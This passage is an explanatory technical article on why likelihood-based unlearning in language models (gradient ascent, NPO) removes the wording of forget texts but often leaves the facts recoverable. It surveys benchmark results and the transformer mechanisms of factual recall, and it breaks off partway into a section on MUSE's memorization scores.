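# Why likelihood-based unlearning stays tied to the wording of the texts it is trained on

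## How likelihood-based unlearning works and how its dependence on wording shows

Machine unlearning is the attempt to make a trained model behave as though part of its training data had never been there. There is demand for it in language models, the systems behind chatbots, because European Union privacy law gives people a right to have their personal data erased, authors object when a model recites their books, and security researchers fear that a model could help someone build a biological weapon. Retraining the model from scratch without the unwanted texts would meet this demand exactly, but it is far too expensive to repeat for every request. Cheaper methods train the finished model a little further. One large family of these methods, likelihood-based unlearning, lowers the probability that the model assigns to the unwanted texts, in the hope that the facts in them disappear as well.

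Likelihood-based unlearning often leaves facts from the unwanted texts in the model. A model that no longer completes a sentence from those texts may still give the same fact when the question is asked in the other direction or is multiple-choice. There are six proposed explanations for this. Several depend on what the training objectives leave unconstrained, so comparing the explanations requires describing the objectives in some detail.

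### The training objectives

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The probability of a whole text $s$ is the product of these, as Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives*, write it:

$$p_\theta(s)=\prod_{i=2}^{n}p_\theta(s_i\mid s_1,\dots,s_{i-1})$$

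The model's weights are $\theta$, the $i$-th token is $s_i$ and the number of tokens is $n$. The training loss is $-\log p_\theta(s)$. The logarithm turns the product of token probabilities into a sum, so every token adds a term. A token with probability 0.5 adds about 0.69, and one with probability 0.01 adds about 4.6. Ordinary training changes the weights to lower this sum. In "Stephen King was born in 1947", both "was" and the year add a term, and the formula does not mark the year as the part that carries the fact.

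Unlearning divides the data into a forget set, whose content the model should lose, and a retain set, on which its behaviour should stay the same. Success is usually judged by comparison with a retrained model, which is trained on the retain set but never on the forget set. Some researchers, such as Wang and colleagues, go further and aim for the worst possible performance on the forget set, even if a retrained model would do better.

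Gradient ascent (GA) is the simplest method. It reverses the sign of the ordinary loss on the forget set $D_F$ and minimises

$$L_{\text{GA}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_F}\big[\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, such as a question, $y$ is the text that should become unlikely after it, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the forget set. For running text without a question, $y$ is the passage. The rationale is that training lowered the loss on these texts, so raising it again should roughly undo what the model learned from them.

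The logarithm of a text's probability falls without limit as the probability approaches zero, so there is always more to gain from lowering the probability of a text that the model has already stopped producing. In *Negative Preference Optimization*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) ran gradient ascent by itself and found that the model's general usefulness quickly dropped to zero and its output turned to gibberish, which they call catastrophic collapse.

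Gradient difference adds a counterweight, an ordinary training loss on the retain set $D_R$:

$$L_{\text{GD}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_F}\big[\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_R}\big[\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

The minus sign means that training raises the likelihood of the retain texts while lowering that of the forget texts. The training program draws one retain text at random for each forget text. The retain term preserves the model's performance on texts that resemble the retain set, but the first term still has no lower bound.

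Negative preference optimization (NPO) changes the first term itself. Zhang and colleagues started from direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains a model on pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer, and dropped the preferred half. What remains is

$$L_{\text{NPO}}(\theta)=\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_F}\left[\log\left(1+\left(\frac{p_\theta(y\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

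The term $p_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the original model gave to the same text, and a frozen copy of that model supplies it. The positive number $\beta$ sets how fast the pressure fades. Because of the added 1, the loss can never fall below zero. The gradient (the direction and size of the weight change) is that of gradient ascent with each text multiplied by a weight:

$$W_\theta(x,y)=\frac{2\,p_\theta(y\mid x)^\beta}{p_\theta(y\mid x)^\beta+p_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)^\beta}$$

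At the start both probabilities are equal, so $W$ is 1 and NPO takes the same first step as gradient ascent. Afterwards $W$ shrinks. With $\beta$ at 0.1, a common setting, $W$ is about 0.67 when a text has become a thousand times less likely and about 0.18 when it has become ten billion times less likely. A thirty-token answer becomes ten billion times less likely when the probability of each token falls by a little more than half. $W$ depends on the probability of the whole text, so it shrinks in the same way regardless of which tokens became less likely.

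As $\beta$ goes to zero, NPO becomes gradient ascent. Zhang and colleagues proved that, for a simple classifier, the distance from the original weights grows linearly with the number of steps under gradient ascent but only logarithmically under NPO. Most experiments add the retain term to NPO as well. None of the three objectives uses I-don't-know answers or other replacement texts.

### The test beds

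*TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) is one of four datasets that come up repeatedly in this literature. It has 20 question-and-answer pairs about each of 200 invented authors. Researchers teach a model these facts by fine-tuning (a short round of extra training) and then try to remove some of the authors. They therefore know exactly where the facts came from, and it is practical for them to retrain a model without those authors.

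The unlearning targets in *RWKU* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2024) are 200 famous real people whom models already know from their original training. This is closer to a real unlearning request, but no retrained model is available for comparison. The benchmark also supplies no forget texts, so the model under test generates them.

*MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tests unlearning on BBC news articles and the Harry Potter books. It separately scores how closely the model's continuation of a passage matches the original wording and how well the model answers questions about the content.

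*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced WMDP, a set of several thousand expert-written, four-option questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. The training texts are research papers and technical documents, while the test is multiple choice, so the form changes between training and testing. Researchers still use this setup, with general Wikipedia text as the retain set, for instance in *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026).

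### Losing the wording and keeping the content

Maini and colleagues warned at the outset that an unlearning method might change a model's outputs only locally, around a particular query, and so create "a false promise of unlearning".

MUSE scores word-for-word recall and question answering separately, each by overlap with the correct text on a scale up to 100. On the news articles, Lee and colleagues found that NPO with a retain term cut recall from 58.4 to 1.2, but question answering about the same articles fell only from 63.9 to 54.6. The retrained model, which was never trained on the articles, scored 20.8 on recall and 33.1 on question answering. The unlearned model was therefore worse than the retrained one at continuing the passages and far better at answering questions about them, so it had lost too much of the wording and too little of the content.

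The gap does not always appear. Without the retain term, gradient ascent and NPO drove both scores to zero, but the models also could no longer answer any questions about the retain set correctly. On the Harry Potter books, NPO removed both the wording and the content even with the retain term, but the score on material the model should have kept fell from 66.9 to 22.8. In these experiments, models forgot the content mainly when they also lost much else. One of the six explanations starts from this pattern.

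### The same fact in four forms

A passage and a question differ in more than form, since continuing a long passage also tests memory for incidental phrasing. Ye, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent*, made a tighter comparison by testing facts about the 200 people in RWKU with plain questions, fill-in-the-blank sentences, and multiple-choice items. Another language model rewrote the fill-in-the-blank items as multiple choice, so those two forms test the same facts. For each item, they recorded the probability of the correct answer before and after unlearning.

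They applied gradient ascent and NPO to running prose about each person. For comparison, they tested two methods that teach the model a reply and so are not likelihood-based in the sense used here. Refusal training fine-tunes the model on questions paired with answers such as "I don't know", and DPO trains it to prefer a refusal to the true answer.

On Llama 3, an open model with eight billion weights, gradient ascent cut the probability of the correct answer by 48.95% on fill-in-the-blank items and by 20.03% on multiple choice. Refusal training cut it by 58.12% on questions, 34.03% on fill-in-the-blank items and just over 5% on multiple choice.

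Ye and colleagues call the general phenomenon form-dependent bias and find two failure patterns. In one, cross-task transfer failure, the effect of unlearning weakens as the test format moves away from the training format. Refusal training shows this clearly. It trains the model on questions, and its effect is weaker on fill-in-the-blank items and weaker still on multiple-choice items.

Unseen token generalization failure affects gradient ascent and NPO most. Their training lowered the probability of "1947" in texts about Stephen King, which helps wherever the model has to write "1947". But in a multiple-choice item the model has to write "A", which no training step made less likely. These likelihood-based methods carried over quite well from prose to questions, a form absent from their training, but a change in the answer's tokens was a larger obstacle.

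The full benchmark, ORT, adds a fourth form to test this directly. It repeats the plain questions but requires the model to spell out the answer letter by letter, which changes the tokens but not the content. ORT also uses all four forms to test the model on facts it should keep, called the retain set. The table gives the percentage fall in the probability of the correct answer, averaged over the first 100 people, with the fall on the retain set in brackets.

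| Model and method | Question | Fill-in-the-blank | Multiple choice | Letter by letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, gradient ascent | 42 (8) | 49 (21) | 20 (8) | 15 (4) |
| Llama 3, NPO | 47 (6) | 53 (21) | 20 (7) | 17 (5) |
| Llama 3, refusal training | 58 (48) | 34 (29) | 6 (5) | 19 (14) |
| Llama 3, DPO | 49 (33) | 27 (20) | 4 (1) | 12 (6) |
| Mistral, gradient ascent | 42 (16) | 41 (16) | 3 (1) | 55 (42) |
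| Mistral, NPO | 53 (27) | 55 (32) | 4 (1) | 80 (72) |
| Mistral, refusal training | 33 (13) | 24 (35) | 11 (12) | rose 3 (rose 7) |
| Mistral, DPO | 36 (16) | 38 (29) | 11 (11) | 51 (45) |

The numbers in brackets change the picture for some cells. Refusal training on Llama 3 looks like the best method for questions until one notices that it did nearly as much damage to questions about other people; the model had partly learned to refuse questions. Mistral's large falls on the letter-by-letter form mostly reflect a model that had become worse at spelling answers out, about anyone. For gradient ascent and NPO on Llama 3 the pattern survives the comparison. The fall on the forget set exceeds the fall on the retain set by 34 to 41 points on plain questions and by only 10 to 12 points on the same questions spelled out. (Ye and colleagues also propose a remedy, ROCR, which edits the weights directly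 and matters later for what it implies about location.)

### Is multiple choice a fair test?

The most quoted of these numbers has a weakness. Multiple-choice questions show the model the correct answer, and recognising an answer is easier than producing it. Even if unlearning had weakened a fact equally in every form, the model could fail a fill-in-the-blank question about it and still pass a multiple-choice one. The experiment would then be measuring the difficulty of the questions as much as their form.

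Guessing makes the fall in multiple-choice probability look smaller than it is. With four options, a model with no knowledge would still put about 25% on the correct letter, whereas its chance of filling a blank correctly is close to zero. Ye and colleagues describe no correction for this. On Llama 3, gradient ascent lowered the multiple-choice probability from 71.48% to 57.16%, a relative fall of 20%. Counting only the part above 25%, the fall is about 31%, which is closer to the 49% fall on blanks but still well below it. With the same correction, the fall under refusal training is about 9%.

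The objection does not apply to the letter-by-letter form, which never shows the answer. On Llama 3, this form gives the smallest effect of any form for gradient ascent and NPO. On Mistral, as the table shows, its effect is too hard to separate from general damage to support a conclusion, so the results are only weak evidence for a general claim.

Free-form questions provide better support. In *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) extracted 25 facts about the 1986 Challenger disaster and asked for each in three ways. A direct question names the topic ("How many seconds after liftoff did the Challenger break apart?"). A reversed question supplies the detail and asks for the topic. An indirect question does not name the topic, so the model must infer which disaster happened in January 1986. Each question had fifteen variants, and a fact counted as forgotten only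 if none of them elicited it.

Training a small Llama model with NPO on an existing, narrower set of questions reduced the share of facts that direct questions could draw out from 92% to 16%. For reversed questions, the share fell from 100% to 92%, a loss of two of the 25 facts. This model was not given multiple-choice questions. Repeating the training on a broader set that included reversed questions and more varied phrasing reduced the share for reversed questions to zero.

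The second result mostly confirms that NPO suppresses the forms of question used in training, since reversed questions were now among them. The indirect questions are a better test because both runs left them out of training. Adding them to the direct questions raised the share of surviving facts from 16% to 28% after the narrow training and from 8% to 12% after the broad one. The effect of broader training does seem to spread to question forms it didn't include, though the difference between 8% and 12% is a single fact about a single topic.

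In the same experiment, gradient difference trained on the narrow questions reduced correct answers to 0% on direct questions and 8% on reversed ones, so its effect did carry over to a question form absent from its training. But correct answers on the retain questions also fell, from 51.1% to 23.8%, compared with 40.8% under NPO. Peleg and colleagues thus find for questions much what the MUSE scores suggest for passages, that narrow damage leaves the fact reachable and broad damage also removes other knowledge.

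Smaller changes of phrasing matter too, but not all of their effect comes from unlearning. *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning* (2026) ranks types of English paraphrase by how often each gives the correct answer a higher likelihood than a competing paraphrase of the same question. After unlearning with SimNPO, a later refinement of NPO, questions rephrased with a modal verb such as "could" did so in 67.6% of comparisons, and questions with altered word order in 41.7%. Before unlearning, the figures were 77.7% and 37.6%, so most of the ranking was already present. Some forms are better at drawing out a fact from any model, so only a comparison with the same model before unlearning, like those Ye and colleagues and Peleg and colleagues make, can show what unlearning added.

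### Six explanations and three questions

Form dependence, then, does not come down to the ease of multiple choice, although its size varies with the model, the method and the breadth of the training questions. The proposed explanations are these:

1. The loss applies to a text, and since a fact can appear in countless texts, making one of them unlikely requires nothing of the others.
2. Much of the weight change falls on template tokens, the generic phrasing of an answer, and too little on the keyword tokens that carry the name or date.
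3. The fact stays stored in the weights, and training only disrupts the retrieval route that leads from the trained wording to the fact and on to the output.
4. Many different weight changes would satisfy the loss, and training settles for the cheapest, which blocks the trained wording and leaves the knowledge alone.
5. The unlearning stopped too early or pushed too gently, and a stronger push of the same kind would reach the other forms as well.
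6. The model has no single stored fact to remove, because different ways of asking draw on partly separate traces.

Some of these explanations can be true together, and the results so far don't distinguish between them because they all concern the model's output. The explanations differ on three questions about the model's internals. The first is whether unlearning changes the parts of the network that store the fact or the steps before and after them. The second is whether the fact can still be read from the model's internal states when it no longer appears in the output. The third is whether a fact that returns after a little further training was there all along or was learned again.

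## How a transformer recalls a fact

Finding where unlearning takes effect requires an account of how the network gets from a prompt to an answer. Researchers have developed a fairly detailed account since 2020, mostly by studying how small open models complete short factual sentences.

### Attention, feed-forward layers and the residual stream

The models discussed here are transformers, networks that process text in a stack of layers. The network first turns each token into a vector, a list of a thousand or more numbers, and every layer then adds something to these vectors. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, write the step at token position $i$ and layer $l$ as

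$$h_i^{(l)}=h_i^{(l-1)}+a_i^{(l)}+m_i^{(l)}$$

The vector $h$, which researchers call the residual stream, is a running total of everything the layers have added at a given token position. Attention adds one contribution, $a$, and a feed-forward layer adds another, $m$.

Attention is the only part that moves information between positions. Each of its many heads assigns weights to the current and earlier positions and brings in information from them in proportion to those weights. Because no position can draw on later ones, the words after the name in "Stephen King was born in" cannot influence the vector at "King". A feed-forward layer works on each position separately, using only the vector built up there.

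After the last layer, the network multiplies the vector at the last position by an output matrix, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary. This gives each token a score, and higher scores become higher probabilities. Since the vector is a sum, the score of a token $t$ is a sum as well:

$$z_t=e_t\cdot h_N^{(0)}+\sum_{l}\big(e_t\cdot a_N^{(l)}+e_t\cdot m_N^{(l)}\big)$$

Here $N$ is the last position and $e_t$ is the token's row in the output matrix. The formula omits a rescaling step. Researchers can use the formula to calculate how much each part of the network directly raises or lowers the score of "1947".

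### Feed-forward layers as key-value memories

A feed-forward layer multiplies its input by one matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function $f$ and multiplies the result by a second matrix. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, showed that the same calculation can be written as a lookup:

$$\text{FF}(x)=\sum_{i} c_i\,v_i,\qquad c_i=f(x\cdot k_i)$$

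Each key $k_i$ is a pattern that the input vector $x$ may match. The better the match, the larger the coefficient $c_i$, and the more of the value vector $v_i$ the layer adds to the residual stream. A common choice of $f$ turns negative numbers into zero, so the layer adds nothing for a key that does not match. The value vectors are weights and stay the same for every input, while the layer computes new coefficients each time. Training can therefore stop a layer from contributing a piece of information by changing the value vector or by keeping its coefficient low. Changing the value vector affects every prompt that activates it, but the coefficient can fall for one wording and stay high for another.

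Geva and colleagues studied what the keys respond to in a 16-layer model with 4,096 key-value pairs per layer. They sampled 160 keys, retrieved the 25 pieces of training text that gave each key its highest coefficients, and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one for every key. Keys in the lower nine layers responded mostly to wording, such as text ending in "substitutes". Keys in the higher layers responded more to topics, such as television shows, in texts with no obvious words in common.

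The value vectors in the upper layers were also somewhat related to the next word. From layer 11 onwards, in up to 3.5% of cases, the token that a value vector favoured most was the word that came next in the text that best matched its key. This rate is low but far above the 0.0004% expected by chance.

Recalling King's birth year draws on many entries in such a memory, not just one. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the pairs in a layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top token was not the top token of any of its individual value vectors. *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts* (Dugan, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) gives a recipe for constructing feed-forward layers that store chosen facts as key-value mappings. This shows that the architecture can hold facts in this way, but not that ordinary training arranges them so neatly.

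### From "Stephen King" to "1947"

The sentence "Stephen King was born in 1947" is an illustration. The experiments behind each step used other facts, in models with 1.5 to 6 billion weights.

To recall a fact about Stephen King, a transformer has to combine "Stephen" with "King", because "King" alone could be a title, a chess piece or any of several people. Google DeepMind's interpretability team studied this step in Pythia, an open model, using the names of 1,500 athletes and the sports they play. Attention in the first two layers gathered the parts of each name at its last token. The next five feed-forward layers turned the combination into a vector from which a linear classifier could read the athlete's sport with about 90% accuracy. Accuracy fell only a little when the input was the name alone, so the lookup seems to run whenever the name appears, regardless of what follows.

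The model also retrieves much more than one fact about a subject. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) multiplied the vector at the subject's last token by the output matrix to see which tokens it scored highest. For "Iron Man", the top tokens in GPT-2 included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". In the upper layers, nearly half of the top 50 tokens came from Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. Switching off a run of early feed-forward layers reduced this share by about 88%, while switching off attention reduced it by less than 30%. The vector at "King" in "Stephen King" therefore probably carries horror, novels, Maine and 1947 together.

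Meng and colleagues tested whether the answer depends on this vector. They ran GPT-2 XL on 1,000 factual statements and added random noise to the subject's tokens, which lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Then they restored one internal vector at a time to its value without the noise. Restoring the vector at the subject's last token in layer 15 of 48 recovered 8.7 points. At that token, restoring feed-forward outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only up to 1.6.

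The model predicts the answer at the last position, "in", so the information that the sentence is about a birth (the relation) has to reach that position. Geva and colleagues prevented the last position from attending to chosen words over a band of layers. Blocking the words outside the subject lowered the answer's probability by 35% to 45%, and blocking the subject lowered it by up to 60%. The relation mattered in earlier layers than the subject did. *Relation Before Entity* (2026) found the same order with a more direct causal test in four model architectures and eight families of prompts. At the last position, the relation took control of the output in the middle layers, and the subject did so only in late layers.

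**Extracting the attribute.** Attention heads in the upper layers then bring the year from "King" to the last position. In GPT-2, Geva and colleagues found that the attention output of at least one layer ranked the final answer first among all tokens for 68.2% of prompts, compared with 31.3% for feed-forward layers. When attention extracted the answer, that answer ranked on average only about thousandth among the tokens favoured by the subject's own vector, so the heads must select it from a lot of other information.

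Individual attention heads select attributes only crudely. In *Summing Up the Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) found heads in Pythia that extract the same attribute of a subject whatever relation is in the prompt. One still raised the model's score for "basketball" after "Michael Jordan is from the country of". Other heads respond to the relation and raise the scores of many answers of the right type, such as country names, almost regardless of the subject. Mixed heads do some of both.

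**Raising the answer token.** The feed-forward layers at the last position also contribute, and in the cases Chughtai and colleagues examined, they mainly raised the scores of all answers of the right type, without favouring the correct one. The correct answer scores highest because it receives support both as an attribute of the subject and as an answer of the right type.

Suppose, for illustration, that the relation adds 4 to the score of every year and the subject adds 3 to the score of each of King's attributes. Then "1947" scores 7, other years score 4 and "horror" scores 3. Probabilities are proportional to the exponential of the score, so "1947" is about 20 times as likely as any other year and about 55 times as likely as "horror".

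### Corrections to the simple sequence

Later studies describe most of the same steps but find that their locations are less orderly. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) looks for the smallest set of layers that the subject's vector must pass through for the model to recall a given attribute. These sets often skip many layers, but the layers that remain perform several necessary intermediate steps. The layers a model needs to recall one fact about King may therefore be unnecessary for recalling another.

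Where a model stores facts also depends on its architecture. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirms the importance of early feed-forward layers in GPT-type models, but finds that factual associations are concentrated more in attention in models based on Qwen, a Chinese open-weight family. Ye and colleagues experimented on Llama and Mistral, so the layer numbers from GPT-2 and Pythia don't directly apply to those models.

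Recall can also follow more than one route at once. Some facts depend on a date, such as who led a country in a particular year. For these, *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026) identifies one route through the subject's last token and another in which the last position draws on the date directly and its own feed-forward layers favour the appropriate answer. The contributions of the two routes add up, and most prompts use both. Removing information from the subject's vector would leave the direct route in place. (The sixth explanation takes such findings further and doubts that there is a single stored fact at all.)

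### Which steps other forms of the question share

"In what year was Stephen King born?" contains the same name, so recognition and lookup should run much as before. Some of the relation's words now come before the name and could in principle influence the lookup, but in the athlete experiment the preceding text made little difference. The last position changes more, because it is now a question mark or a marker that opens the model's reply, and the network has to assemble the relation there from different words. The same is true of a fill-in-the-blank item, where the model reads the whole sentence, including anything after the gap, before it answers.

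The model's processing of two wordings can converge again if both produce a similar signal for the relation. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) describes earlier work in which researchers isolated this signal at the last token and transplanted it from one prompt into another. Where the transplant works, the same extraction heads can presumably work for both wordings.

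Convergence is a matter of degree, however. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025) compares the parts of the network involved in short and long answers about the same fact. These parts overlapped more for facts that a model got right in both formats than for facts it got right in only one. This is a correlation in models that had not undergone unlearning, but it suggests that short and long answers share more of their route for some facts than for others.

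A question's wording seems to affect the answer mainly in a model's later layers. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) examines three cases in which rephrasing a question turned a correct answer into a wrong one. The preferences for the competing answers differed little in the early and middle layers but clearly in the later ones. Three selected cases can't establish a cause, and the paper treats them only as diagnostic. In a much larger comparison, *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) tests 31 models with prompts that contradict a memorised fact. Rephrasing the question alone could shift the rate of memorised answers by as much as 95 percentage points. There too, the preference for one answer became readable mainly in late layers. Evidently, whether a model gives a fact it has available can depend on how the question is phrased.

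A multiple-choice question differs even more from the original sentence. The name still starts the lookup, but the prompt now contains "1947" as one of the options and the model has to output a letter. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) divides the remaining work into deciding which option is right and binding it to its letter. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) discusses the attention heads at the last position that raise the letter's score. The model never has to make "1947" the most likely next token, so it doesn't need the steps that raise its score at the end of "Stephen King was born in".

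Spelling out the answer should require the same lookup and most of the same extraction as answering a plain question. But the model outputs single-character tokens, so lowering the score of the whole token "1947" doesn't necessarily affect them.

A reversed question such as "Which horror writer was born in Maine in 1947?" does not contain the writer's name, so the network cannot start a lookup from that name. Chughtai and colleagues argue that models store facts in one-directional tables, and that training on one direction therefore has little effect on the other. Meng and colleagues likewise report that changing a fact in both directions takes two separate edits. In the Challenger experiment by Peleg and colleagues, NPO suppressed far more answers to direct questions than to reversed ones. Training could have produced that gap even if it had completely removed what the network looks up from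 the word "Challenger". So although reversed questions are a fair test of whether a model has lost a fact, they are a poor guide to how deep in the network the change lies.

A reversed multiple-choice question is even easier. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) reports that models can pick out answers to reversed questions that they fail to produce unaided. A likely reason is that the options include the names, and each name can start its own forward lookup.

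### Where training could lower the answer

Gradient ascent and NPO lower the probability of "1947" after "Stephen King was born in". Every step described above contributes to that probability, so changing any of them can reduce the loss. In the invented example, "1947" no longer scores higher than other years once its score in this sentence falls by 3. Training can remove the contribution from "King", or it can leave that contribution in place and add a negative one elsewhere. The change could happen in five main places.

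At the stage of **subject recognition**, the network could stop responding to "Stephen King" as a familiar name. *Sparse-Autoencoder-Guided Internal Representation Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Yamashita, Ito and colleagues, 2025) isolates internal features that are active mainly for names a model knows, and others that are active mainly for invented names. Its method, which is not likelihood-based, trains the model to activate the second group in response to the target. This change should carry over to every wording that uses the name, but the model would forget King's novels as well as his birthday. The method therefore suits a request to forget a person but is far too broad for a request to forget one fact.

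If unlearning changed the **lookup**, the network would still recognize the name but would no longer retrieve the year at "King". Every wording that names him should then fail to produce the year, because they all rely on that retrieval. This is closest to what people usually mean by forgetting a fact, although the network might still answer the reversed question, which gives the year and asks for the name.

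If training changes **extraction**, the year is still available at "King" but no longer reaches the last position. Forgetting should extend to other wordings that use the same heads. The model may still answer multiple-choice questions correctly, since matching the year against the printed options could rely on other heads. Each head extracts facts about many subjects, so a large change to the head itself would also damage recall of other people's birth years. A change in when the head attends to "King" could be more selective.

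**Late promotion** depends on the vector at the last position, which carries some information about the prompt's whole wording. Training could lower the coefficients that make "1947" more likely at this stage, or raise others that make it less likely. Either change should affect only prompts that produce a similar vector and should be completed with the same token.

Finally, training could change the row for "1947" in the **output matrix**. This would make the year less likely in every context, including other people's biographies and any retain text that mentions it, so a retain term should discourage this change. In practice, the matrix hardly changes. *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Hong, Zou and colleagues, 2024) found a cosine similarity above 0.999 between its values before and after unlearning, where 1 means the same direction.

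The table gives the predicted effect of a change that is complete at one place and absent elsewhere. "Lost" means the model can no longer give the birth year in that form or, for the reversed question, name King.

| Place of the change | Question or blank | Multiple choice | Letter by letter | Reversed question | Likely side effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject recognition | Lost | Lost | Lost | Mostly kept | Other facts about King are lost |
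| Lookup | Lost | Lost | Lost | Mostly kept | Small |
| Extraction | Lost where the same heads serve | Partly kept | Mostly lost | Kept | Other birth years may suffer |
| Late promotion | Lost in similar wordings | Kept | Mostly kept | Kept | Small, unless all years suffer |
| Output matrix | Lost | Kept | Kept | Kept | "1947" becomes unlikely everywhere |

These are inferences from the recall experiments, but Meng and colleagues tested part of the reasoning by editing GPT-2 XL at two of the places so that it would put the Eiffel Tower in Rome. One edit changed a feed-forward layer at the lookup, and the other trained the attention weights in layer 33. Both edited models completed the trained sentence with "Rome". When they asked each model what the Eiffel Tower is, the first model's answer described it as the symbol of Rome, while the second's described a symbol of France and mentioned Paris.

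The comparison over 7,500 false facts also includes ordinary fine-tuning of a single layer, the closest counterpart to gradient ascent because it raises a text's likelihood, whereas gradient ascent lowers it. The lookup edit made the new answer more likely than the old one in 100% of the trained sentences and 96.4% of the paraphrases. Fine-tuning with a tight limit on the weight change did so in 99.1% of the trained sentences but only 48.7% of the paraphrases. Removing the limit raised the paraphrase figure to 87.9%, but the share of related subjects that kept their correct answers fell to 40.4%, from 78.1% before any edit. Much as in the unlearning results, fine-tuning either missed many paraphrases or damaged related facts.

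All this concerns inserting facts, and removing them may work differently. An edit at a given layer can succeed by adding a new signal strong enough to override the old one, so its success does not prove that the original fact was stored at that layer.

The Llama 3 results of Ye and colleagues show a weaker effect on multiple choice and spelled-out answers. Compared with the patterns in the table, this looks most like a change in extraction or late promotion. A partial change to the lookup could produce a similar pattern on multiple choice, because a weakened trace of the year at "King" might still be enough to pick it from the options, but it would explain the spelled-out answers less well.

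The predictions may also need to vary from fact to fact. *A Mechanistic Perspective and Circuit-Guided Difficulty Metric for Unlearning* (Cheng, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) traced which connections in the original model contributed to each answer in TOFU. Answers that were easy to unlearn relied on shorter paths in the early and intermediate layers, while those that were hard to unlearn relied on longer paths closer to the output. On new forget sets chosen using these traces, NPO scored 57.9 out of 100 for forgetting on the easy set and 35.7 on the hard one. If training only had to suppress the final steps, one might expect answers that depend on late paths to be easier to unlearn. Perhaps several such paths contribute to a hard answer, and training has to counter all of them.

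## First view: the loss targets a text, and a text is not a fact

The simplest explanation of form dependence relies only on the loss, not on a theory of how a network stores facts. The formulas for gradient ascent and NPO contain the probability of each text in the forget set, and the retain term adds the probabilities of the retain texts. The forget set may include "Stephen King was born in 1947" but probably not "Stephen King turned 50 in 1997", so the second sentence's probability appears nowhere in the loss. A fact can be expressed in indefinitely many ways, and a forget set has a limited number of texts, so on this view we should expect most expressions of the fact to survive.

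Suppose someone attaches a filter to the original model. Whenever the text so far matches the opening of a forget text, the filter pushes the probability of that text's next token close to zero. Otherwise it changes nothing. The filtered model can make the gradient ascent loss arbitrarily low and bring the NPO loss arbitrarily close to zero. It does as well on the retain set as the original model, unless a retain text shares an opening with a forget text. It also answers every question about King's birth, because the filter never acts on the questions. The objectives therefore don't favour a model that has lost the fact over this one.

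Lowering the probability of one text can even make its paraphrases more likely. The probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to 1, so when "1947" becomes less likely after "Stephen King was born in", other tokens become more likely. One of them might be "September", which can continue as "September 1947" and give the same year.

### Reciting a text and knowing a fact

Research on memorization distinguishes verbatim memorization from semantic knowledge. Verbatim memorization is the ability to continue a text word for word from its opening. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026), in *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, count a sequence as memorized if its first $k$ tokens lead the model to output the next $k$ without error, with $k$ set to 16, 32 or 50. Semantic knowledge is the ability to answer varied questions about the content. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*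 (2026) describes it as factual associations that a prompt can draw out without reproducing the training text.

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* also distinguishes encoding a fact from knowing it. Under its definitions, a model encodes a fact if at least one context elicits the fact, and knows it only if it answers correctly across different phrasings and directions. One wrong answer is therefore enough to show that a model no longer knows a fact, but to show that it no longer encodes the fact, the model would have to fail every possible question. Training that makes a model fail on a few prompts can therefore leave the fact encoded even though the model no longer knows it.

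How far what a text conveys can be separated from its wording depends on the material. A poem is almost entirely its wording, so a model that can still summarize a poem but can no longer produce its lines has lost most of what the poet wanted removed.

With a phone number, the string and the fact nearly coincide, since the digits can be written in few ways beyond changing the spacing or spelling them out. But there are many ways to ask for the number, and unlearning "Call Anna Weber on 555-0142" lowers the probability of the digits only after "Call Anna Weber on", not after "Anna Weber's number is".

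Stephen King's birth year is a link between his name and 1947, and a text can express that link through an age, an anniversary or a comparison with another event. *FictionalQA* (2025) shows how much texts can vary by turning each sheet of invented facts into news articles, social media posts, encyclopedia entries, instruction manuals and blog posts.

Reciting a text and knowing the fact it states are not independent, though. *SoK* (2023), an overview of memorization research, points out that a model which has memorized a text describing a fact has also memorized the fact, if only in a low-level form. So a model cannot recite a sentence that states King's birth year if it has entirely lost the year, but it may stop reciting the sentence and still have the year.

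### MUSE's two memorization scores

To calculate MUSE's score for verbatim memorization, Lee and colleagues give the model $f$ the first $l$ tokens of a forget text $x$ and compare its continuation with the real one:

$$\text{VerbMem}=\frac{1}{|D_F|}\sum_{x\in D_F}\text{ROUGE}\big(f(x_{[:l]}),\,x_{[l+1:]}\big)$$

For knowledge, they replace the opening with a question $q$ and the real continuation with the correct answer $a$:

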